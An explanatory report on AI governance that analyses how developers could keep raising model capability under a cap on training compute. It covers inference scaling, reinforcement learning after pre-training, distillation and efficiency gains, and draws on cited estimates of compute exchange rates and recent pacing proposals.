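# How AI capability can keep rising under a cap on training compute

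## What a cap on training compute limits, and what substitution means

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and for years the developers who used the most generally had the most capable models. Some people who want AI to advance more slowly have therefore proposed a cap on training compute, for example a maximum for any single training run that rises a little each year. But training compute is only one of the things that make a model capable, and a developer who isn't allowed to use more of it can try to improve the others.

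A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. In training, a computer uses the model to predict a token, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. This work consists of multiplications and additions and is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, written in powers of ten, so 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

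As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, about two to predict the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), leading models had trained on around 15 trillion tokens by the start of 2025. A model that used a trillion parameters on each of those tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9e25 FLOP. Running the finished model skips the second part, so each token takes about a third as much compute as it did in training.

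### Where the compute goes

Developers spend compute in four places. Pre-training has traditionally used the most: the model goes through trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts, a scoring system grades them, and training shifts the model towards what scored well. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

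Inference is the third use: running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, without changing its parameters. A single answer takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training, but a popular model answers a great many questions, and recent "reasoning" models generate long chains of intermediate tokens before they reply. Research experiments are the last and least visible use. Before committing to a large run, developers test designs, data mixtures and training settings in many smaller runs, which don't train the released model's parameters.

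Of these four, pre-training became the stand-in for capability, and Caputo gives the reasons. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls regularly as compute and data rise. Loss in turn tracks practical ability reasonably well, so a regulator who knew the inputs could forecast roughly what a run would produce. The inputs, above all chips and electricity, were also scarce and physical, so only a few large companies could buy enough of them, and outsiders could track which companies had. A developer can also calculate the FLOP before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet.

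Caputo himself argued that this arrangement was breaking down. In January 2025 he cited reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest pre-training runs, while reasoning models kept improving by another route. More recent data count against the first point. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. OpenAI's measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These figures come from one company and measure loss on text from its own codebase, but they don't suggest that pre-training has stalled.

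That does not make the FLOP count a good proxy again, though, because loss can fall faster without more FLOP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an informal remark by a staff member at METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis. The staff member thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research reflects gains in compute efficiency rather than more compute. If this is right, pre-training still matters a great deal, but the FLOP count is a worse guide to it than it used to be.

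### Thresholds, ceilings and growth caps

Some rules on training compute set a threshold above which a developer has extra obligations, such as a notification or a safety evaluation, but do not prohibit larger runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. A United States executive order set its threshold at 1e26 FLOP until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Supporters of these thresholds want them to do little more than trigger such obligations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but unsuitable for deciding on its own what safety measures they need. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the number as a filter.

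A ceiling prohibits any training run above a permanently fixed number of FLOP. A growth cap is a limit that rises on a schedule. If the allowance (the FLOP permitted for one run) starts at A₀ and may grow by g orders of magnitude a year, it is A₀ × 10^(g·t) after t years.

The type of limit affects a developer's incentive to substitute. Under a threshold, a company that keeps its run small avoids some paperwork and scrutiny. Under a ceiling or a growth cap, a company at the limit can lawfully build a better model only by using something the rule does not count, so it has a much stronger incentive to find such things. An error in the proxy also does more harm under a ceiling or growth cap, because the rule has no second stage in which an evaluator looks more closely.

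The growth rate used below, 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) or about 58% a year, comes from a target suggested in 2023 as a counterpart to the 2°C goal in climate policy. The target would have kept the growth of training runs worldwide below that rate from 2020 to 2050. GPT-4 was already above the limit, so in practice the target would have frozen the largest runs until about 2029.

This worked example starts with an allowance of 5e26 FLOP, which is the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025. The allowance grows by 0.2 OOM a year and applies to a developer whose total compute, for all purposes, triples every year. The comparison is Epoch's long-run trend for the training compute of frontier models, which grows about 5x a year. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that the largest run takes a tenth of the developer's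 compute at the start.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance at 0.2 OOM a year | 5e26 | 7.9e26 | 1.26e27 | 2.0e27 |
| Largest run on a 5x trend | 5e26 | 2.5e27 | 1.25e28 | 6.3e28 |
| Developer's total compute (start = 1) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Largest permitted run as a share of that total | 10% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

After three years, the cap holds the largest run to about a thirtieth of the compute it would have used on trend. This somewhat overstates the cap's effect, because the trend cannot continue for long. A run that grows 5x a year takes a larger share each year of a total that grows 3x a year. If the largest run kept a constant share of the total, it would reach 1.35e28 FLOP, about seven times the allowance.

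The tripling is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that compute spending is growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, and a dollar tends to buy more computation each year as chips improve. The bottom row of the table matters most here. The cap doesn't limit how many chips the developer has, only how many it can use for one run and for how long. By the third year, more than 98% of the developer's compute is outside that run.

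### What counts as substitution

A substitute is any way of raising capability that does not need a larger pre-training run, and substitution is a developer's use of one because a cap rules out the larger run. A substitute's worth on a given test is the amount of extra pre-training compute that would have brought the same improvement. If a technique raises a model trained with 5e26 FLOP to the score that a 5e27 model would have reached without it, the technique is worth one order of magnitude of compute on that test, which in the example equals five years of permitted growth. The same technique might be worth nothing on a different test.

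When a developer substitutes one kind of compute for another, the useful figure is the exchange rate, which is how many times as much of one kind the developer needs to keep performance equal after a tenfold cut in the other. In a made-up example, if a model with a tenth of the pre-training compute needed 30 times as much inference compute per task to match its larger rival, the exchange rate would be 30.

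Substitutes get around a FLOP count by three different mechanisms, and a regulator would need a different remedy for each.

The most direct form of substitution is moving compute to a use that the rule does not count. After three years, the developer in the example has 27 times its original compute, but its largest permitted run is only four times the original size. It can use the rest for longer reasoning on each answer, or for RL if the rule counts only pre-training (laws differ on how much post-training they include). Both still run on chips in data centres, so a regulator could in principle cover them by counting more uses of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in defence of compute thresholds, suggests doing this for RL and even for inference.

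Counting more compute toward the cap doesn't stop a developer from getting more out of each counted FLOP. Better algorithms and training data lower the loss while the total stays the same. Effective compute is raw training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods improved enough to halve the FLOP needed for a given result every year, the allowance in the example would effectively grow by about 3.2x a year instead of 1.58x. To hold progress to the intended rate, a regulator would have to keep lowering the allowance as methods improved, or measure the resulting model.

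The remaining mechanism is building on an existing model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher, and the student picks up abilities that took far more compute to create the first time. A developer can also continue training a finished model, either its own or one that somebody else has released. The FLOP used to train the earlier model belong to a separate run, possibly by another company and possibly before the cap took effect. A rule that counted them toward the new model would need a record of the models that the new one was derived from.

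Some techniques combine these mechanisms. Overtraining a small model means giving it more tokens per parameter than would yield the lowest loss for the training compute. This uses counted FLOP slightly inefficiently, but the resulting model takes less compute to run, so the developer can generate more tokens with the same uncounted inference compute.

### What the current proposals would limit

The two companies that have said most about slowing down would limit something other than FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which, as Kaplan points out, does not depend on RL at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to limit capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also focuses on capability, defining pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level are created. Limits on inputs remain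 part of the debate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative proposals so far. *AI breakout time*, a plan for an enforceable pause, includes the number of GPUs (AI chips) that one organisation may hold among its possible limits. At least one draft international agreement sets its limits in FLOP, which inspectors would verify by tracking chips.

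In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models' capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing the frontier.

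None of the five applies only to pre-training. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally. The speed limit would apply to finished models. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance the next generation. On pacing, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account, reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and authorities could block the training or deployment of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for the thresholds. In principle, a capability threshold would catch a model however its developer had made it capable, which a FLOP count cannot do, but its effectiveness would depend on the tests.

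Anthropic's own delay, which Amodei describes in the same essay, differs in that it concerns pre-training alone. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work, meaning the effort to make models behave as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it needed to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

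Smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to a note to the essay reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams, to safety and related work, according to Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Moving them may slow other work as well as the postponed run.

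Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". Anthropic released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and neither can have depended on a run that had not started. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one.

Even taken at face value, the delay would shrink the largest training run much less than a growth cap would. On a trend of 5x a year, a six-week delay corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in the size of that run. In its first year alone, the example's cap would reduce the largest run of a developer on the same trend by a factor of about 3.2, and it would leave that developer with far more unused compute for substitutes.

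## Spending more compute on each answer

A developer that can't use its spare chips for a larger training run can use them to run its existing model for longer on each task. Researchers call this inference scaling, and the compute it uses doesn't count as training FLOP.

### How extra compute improves an answer

The most common method is a long chain of thought. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that has to answer immediately can't do more work on a hard problem than on an easy one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Each new token takes the earlier ones as input, so later steps can build on earlier steps or correct them. The compute for an answer rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that, on three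 benchmarks of maths and science questions, an otherwise similar model without this reasoning ability would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model.

Repeated sampling works because models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question produces different answers. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The developer then has to find the correct solution, which is easy if the answer is a computer program that must pass automatic tests or a proof that software can check. For an essay, a less reliable judge has to choose, and the gain stops beyond some number of attempts because the judge can't tell the best answers from the merely plausible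 ones.

Search uses the compute more selectively. The game-playing program AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, in which the model suggests promising moves and the program examines the resulting positions, exploring the best-looking branches more deeply. Each position takes one run of the model, so compute grows with the number of positions examined. Researchers have applied a similar idea to language models, searching over lines of reasoning instead of moves.

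Several copies of a model can also work on one task at the same time, dividing the work and exchanging messages. Each copy is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running code or searching the web. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as a simple chat. Using several agents helps partly because models handle very long texts poorly, so a developer can use more tokens productively by splitting them up.

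### Curves of equal performance

One way to compare these methods with a larger training run is to plot training compute against inference compute per task and connect the combinations that reach the same score. Where the curve slopes, a developer can substitute one kind of compute for the other, and the steepness gives the exchange rate. Near each end, the curve runs almost parallel to an axis, so even a huge increase in one kind of compute replaces almost none of the other. The length of the sloping part is the technique's span. A developer needs both a good exchange rate and a long enough span, because a rate of 10 is of little use for making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute if the span ends after the first factor of ten.

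Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, supplied the estimates that later writers start from. They fitted such curves to published results for several techniques, including AlphaZero agents playing the board game Hex and AlphaCode, a model that writes programs. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute at the price of somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Their more detailed expectations depend on the task:

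| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 OOM | 1–2 OOM |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 2 OOM | 2–3 OOM |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 3–4 OOM | 5–6 OOM |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific factual knowledge, since thinking for longer doesn't supply facts the model never learned. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the trade in the last row only in coding and formal mathematics. They had low confidence in its long span because they got it by extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, the gain from extra attempts eventually fell to zero.

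The spans of different techniques can add up, but only if the techniques work in different ways. In Hex, combining search with a different ratio of training data to model size gave a span close to the sum of their separate spans. Search and repeated sampling both run the model many times, so their spans would probably overlap. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that combinations can span at most two to three orders of magnitude on tasks where answers can't be checked easily.

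The exchange rate between training and search compute also changes with the level of performance. For weak Hex players, one order of magnitude of training compute could replace a little more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of search. For strong players, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search could replace 1.6 of training. Near perfect play, a larger model alone could not close the remaining gap, so there was no exchange rate at all. This makes it risky to apply an exchange rate from one generation of models to the next.

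### Evidence from reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data on chains of thought to estimate an exchange rate for them, but reasoning models have since provided more. Ruiloba Portilla analyzed the newer data as a fellow at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), whose technical governance team wants an international agreement prohibiting training runs above 1e24 FLOP. The analysis combines benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens generated and averaged the ten best scores in each band. A second version repeats this separately for models in different bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide.

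Models with more training compute generally scored higher at any given number of tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 1e24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the first row of the table above, so the result still broadly agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. However, making up for a roughly tenfold cut in training compute takes fewer extra tokens than the published figure implies.

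The increase in FLOP is smaller than the increase in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute for each token. Under the recipe that gives the lowest loss for the training compute, parameters and training tokens grow in about the same proportion. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is then smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens with it therefore takes 14.4 / 3.2, or about 4.5, times the FLOP.

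Real models don't always follow that recipe. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion). At that ratio, generating 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take about ten times the FLOP. The GPQA-Diamond result therefore suggests an exchange rate of roughly 4.5 to 10 in FLOP.

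This is one score on one benchmark, and its precision is doubtful. The training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates, and some combinations of token band and compute band contain few results. The comparison is also between different models rather than versions of one model. The best performers in a low-compute band are probably recent models with better training data and methods, so some of what looks like inference substituting for training compute may be ordinary progress in efficiency. However, the result was similar on Artificial Analysis's long-context test, where models trained with 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 1e24 to 1e25 FLOP.

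Ruiloba Portilla also grouped the models by half-year of release, and in every period the scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. In most periods the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score. Newer models scored better with the same number of tokens. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew too, most clearly on AIME (a competition maths test) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). A regulator therefore can't rely on a single measurement of the plateau for the life of the rule.

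The two gpt-oss models show how much the value of extra tokens depends on the task. Artificial Analysis ran both models at low and high reasoning effort, which gives two data points per model on each benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more than the smaller one on the harder benchmarks.

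The data suggest that inference substitutes for training less effectively on harder and longer tasks, the opposite of what Ruiloba Portilla concludes from them. If the larger model gains more from each extra token, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them, and the smaller one needs a steeply growing number of tokens to catch up. Inference was the better substitute on the easier tasks, where the small model could already do reasonably well. Two points per line are weak evidence for any general rule, but the result is reassuring for a cap, since regulators mostly worry about the hard tasks.

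### Could inference defeat a limit on training compute?

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because their developers changed the training as well as the number of tokens. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), separated the two effects for an early reasoning model by comparing it with its base model. RL notably improved performance even at the same length of reasoning, but it also let the model use chains of thought about 30 times as long, which contributed much more. RL added only roughly 1% to the training compute, while the longer reasoning multiplied the compute used for each answer by about 30.

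Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found a similar pattern in a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. He found the same gain for Anthropic's first reasoning model and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, though other combinations of model and test levelled off below 80%. Achieving the same gain by increasing RL compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

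If most of the gain comes at the time of use, a rule that covers only training may miss it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 1e24 FLOP, well below the thresholds in European and American rules. He writes that with 10,000 times the inference compute, it might perform at the level of a model trained with 1e27 FLOP. At first, somebody might do this for only a few important tasks, with an even larger increase in inference compute.

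The example assumes that four orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace three of training compute. That ratio is plausible because it falls within the range Villalobos and Atkinson found, but on most tasks they expected inference to replace much less training compute, about one order of magnitude for language tasks in general and about two for step-by-step reasoning. They expected it to replace three or more only where checking answers takes little compute, and thought this would take five or six orders of magnitude of inference rather than four. Ruiloba Portilla also treats the plateaus as a reason to doubt that inference could make a 1e24 model match a 1e27 model.

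Ord grants that current techniques often reach a plateau that no amount of extra compute overcomes, but he argues that developers keep finding ways to move it. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because the two models were trained differently, this is good evidence that better training raises the useful amount of inference, but weaker evidence that a developer can usefully increase the inference compute of one finished model by a factor of 10,000.

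Ord wants to keep compute thresholds because models trained with a lot of compute also gain from inference, so they will probably remain the most capable. This is a good argument for a threshold used as a filter but a weaker one for a growth cap, because inference scaling can make the best model more capable without changing the ranking.

### Repeated sampling after post-training

The estimates for repeated sampling come largely from AlphaCode, a 2022 model that predates today's heavy use of RL. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* that post-training usually makes repeated sampling less valuable. They compared 14 open-weight base models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. The models made up to 128 attempts at each task on three benchmarks that require several steps with tools, such as finding and buying a suitable product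 in a simulated online shop.

The post-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them in most cases as the number of attempts grew. On the shopping benchmark, the base version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was ahead of the post-trained version after about three attempts. After 128 attempts, it had solved more than 85% of tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. The 4-billion-parameter base model still hadn't caught up after 128 attempts.

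Post-training increases both the share of tasks that a model always solves and the share that it never solves. In the Gemma example, the first rose from zero to 26.0% and the second from 12.4% to 44.0%, while the share that the model solved on some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% to 30.0%. Extra attempts help only with this last group. If a model solves each of two tasks half the time, its average success on the first attempt is 50%, and after eight attempts it has almost certainly solved both. If training turns these into one task that it always solves and one that it never solves, the first-attempt average is still 50%, but more attempts can't raise the share of tasks solved.

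Oh and colleagues turn this into a single measure. Let pass@k be the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over tasks. For a budget of K attempts, they define

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)], with the sum running from k = 1 to K − 1.

S(K) lies between 0 and 1 and is high if a model gets many of its successes through retries. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's S(K) minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

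A developer under a cap therefore can't simply add the gain from RL to the gain from repeated sampling. But some of the loss can be avoided. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, Oh and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling during RL, making it higher for problems the model was failing and lower for problems it had mastered. In the puzzle game Sokoban, this raised first-attempt success from 46.5% to 61.1% and success within 128 attempts from 55.0% to 69.7%, though the model had reached 76.6% within 128 attempts before this RL. A developer could also keep the base model and use it wherever answers can be checked reliably.

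It is unclear how far the result extends to the strongest models. The study's models are small by current standards, and the main comparisons were run with the post-trained models' thinking mode off, so they measure repeated sampling without long chains of thought. The base models also needed a simple prompt and lenient handling of their tool commands. Without that help, their success rate within 32 attempts on one benchmark fell from 49% to about 15%.

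### Many agents on one task

A large group of agents, or swarm, could extend inference scaling beyond the point where lengthening a single chain of thought stops helping. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* presents the optimistic case. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and rewards for reaching goals together. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. If models can learn to cooperate, the poor results of earlier multi-agent systems may not predict how well later ones will do.

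In Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*|

Ramez Naam, a futurist and writer, accepts that adding agents speeds up work because they can handle many problems at once, but he finds that on harder problems the gain often shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that there are fewer experiments to go on than he would like. Solving a mathematical problem with many agents doesn't settle how much they help on hard problems in general, because proofs are among the easiest results to check, which favours methods that make many attempts.

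Coordination can also fail. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian trade magazine *Mreža*, describes an experiment by researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard University. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. This is a narrow task, and the best group size would surely differ on others.

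The case for swarms may be strongest when a single agent's work no longer fits in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). In a 2026 online comment, Ord notes that the usual scaling curves stop short of the limits of modern context windows. The limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a million tokens. A model that exceeds its limit has to compress its earlier work into a summary. Ord guesses that further tokens then help somewhat less, so adding agents might become competitive. But agents with 900,000 tokens each can't read all of one another's work either, and would also have to rely on summaries. He considers the question hard to settle.

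### Why the best performance reaches few users

Training a model takes compute once, but inference takes compute every time someone uses the model. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people who each ask one question a day for a year, at 1,000 tokens per question. Generating those roughly 110 trillion tokens would take about ten times as much compute as efficiently training a model of GPT-3's size. If each answer took 100 times as many tokens, a year of answers would take about a thousand times as much compute as the training.

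When there are only a few tasks, running a smaller model for longer can take less total compute than training a larger one. Suppose that Ord's model trained with 1e24 FLOP could match one trained with 1e27 FLOP by using 10,000 times the inference compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson put the compute for one token near the square root of the training compute, which here is about 1e12 FLOP. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens then takes 1e15 FLOP, and one with 10,000 times the compute takes 1e19. The developer could produce about 100 million of these longer answers before training the larger model would have used less compute. The 300 million users above would exceed that number within a day, while a laboratory with a few thousand hard problems would stay far below it.

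Inference scaling lets a developer under a training cap reach high capability, but only on relatively few tasks. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times the inference compute to reach a given level of performance, the developer's chips can handle only 1% as many tasks as they could with an equally capable model that didn't need the extra compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep models that use this much inference for a few customers or for internal work, including their own AI research. Ord notes that by late 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that use the most inference.

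The GPQA-Diamond exchange rate of 4.5 to 10 gives a rough estimate of the extra compute needed in the earlier example of a growth cap. After three years, the allowance was about a seventh of what the developer would have used had its largest run kept a constant share of its compute. Making up that difference takes about 3.5 to 7 times the FLOP per task, so the developer could complete 14% to 29% as many tasks as with the larger model. Measured against the full 5x trend, the gap is about thirtyfold. Closing it would take 10 to 32 times the FLOP per task, and it may be too large for the technique to close.

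The extra cost of a given level of performance may not last long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on Artificial Analysis's combined index has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. The estimate varies widely with the score and the method, and one version that leaves out an outlier gives a factor of 27. At those rates, an answer that costs 100 times too much for general use would become affordable in 13 to 17 months. Better-trained small models and cheaper hardware both contribute to the fall in price, and a cap on the FLOP used in the largest training run would stop neither.

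## Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Models learn to use long chains of thought mainly through RL, so the gains from inference scaling depend on a stage of training that some compute caps would not cover. A developer can also use RL to keep improving a model it has already pre-trained, with chips that a cap won't let it use for a larger pre-training run.

### One step of training

An RL run repeats the same cycle of attempts, grading and weight updates thousands of times. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical step in which the model attempted 48 maths problems 16 times each, or 768 attempts. Each attempt could contain about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

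Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and the model solves a problem in 4 of its 16 attempts, for an average score of 0.25. Training subtracts this average from each score, so a correct attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

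Very hard problems therefore use up a lot of compute for little learning. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that N attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, 16 attempts give a usable mixture only 1.6% of the time. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that such a problem may need 10,000 or more attempts before the update is stable.

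Software can score maths answers and computer programs with very little compute. For other work, developers often use a reward model, a separate model trained to grade attempts. Reward models can grade intermediate steps as well as the final result, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) points out that running them takes more inference.

### How much of the compute is inference

Writing the attempts is inference, and it takes up a large part of an RL run, though the share depends on whether one counts FLOP or chip time. By the earlier rule of thumb, writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so a run that trained once on every token it generated would use only a quarter of its FLOP for writing. Inference exceeds half of the FLOP only if the run discards more than two-thirds of its tokens, for example because whole groups of attempts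 got the same score, or if reward models add a lot of work.

Inference takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. To estimate development costs, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their peak speed in RL and 15–35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, an hour of RL performs half as many FLOP as an hour of pre-training, so a developer that divided its chip time equally between the two would use only a third of its training FLOP on RL. Epoch AI's ranges are assumptions rather than measurements, and the leading companies say little about how they actually divide their chip time.

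Inference for RL is also easier to spread over several sites than pre-training is. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, describes a training run in which clusters in the United States and Europe generated the attempts and downloaded the changes to the weights after each step. The model has about a trillion parameters, but the changes took up only a few gigabytes, so these clusters needed no direct connection to the one doing the training. An inspector looking for a single large training site would see only part of a run like this.

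### Why a long attempt teaches so little

RL uses many FLOP for how much the model learns. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord explains why, measuring learning in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

In pre-training, the model finds out the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can infer most of that information from the context, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

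In RL, a task that the model either passes or fails gives it at most one bit of information per attempt, and it gets the full bit only when it passes half the time. At a pass rate of 5%, an attempt gives about 0.29 bits on average, because failure was the likely outcome. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so each token yielded less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt needs around a million tokens. He concludes that RL on the hardest current tasks gives something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

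These numbers are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not learn everything in its pre-training data, and much of what it does learn is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. In reinforcement learning, whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, and partial credit can convey more than one bit.

The argument also doesn't by itself explain why extra RL compute brings slow gains. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, a developer would need 10,000 times the compute to reach a given level, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as it does in pre-training. Returns are worse only if the inefficiency grows during training, as it would if attempts got longer. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number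 of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

### The first gains, and how quickly RL grew

Despite this inefficiency, the first large uses of RL on reasoning brought big improvements. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. It thinks that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. The gains also include the effect of o1's longer reasoning, so they aren't due to RL alone.

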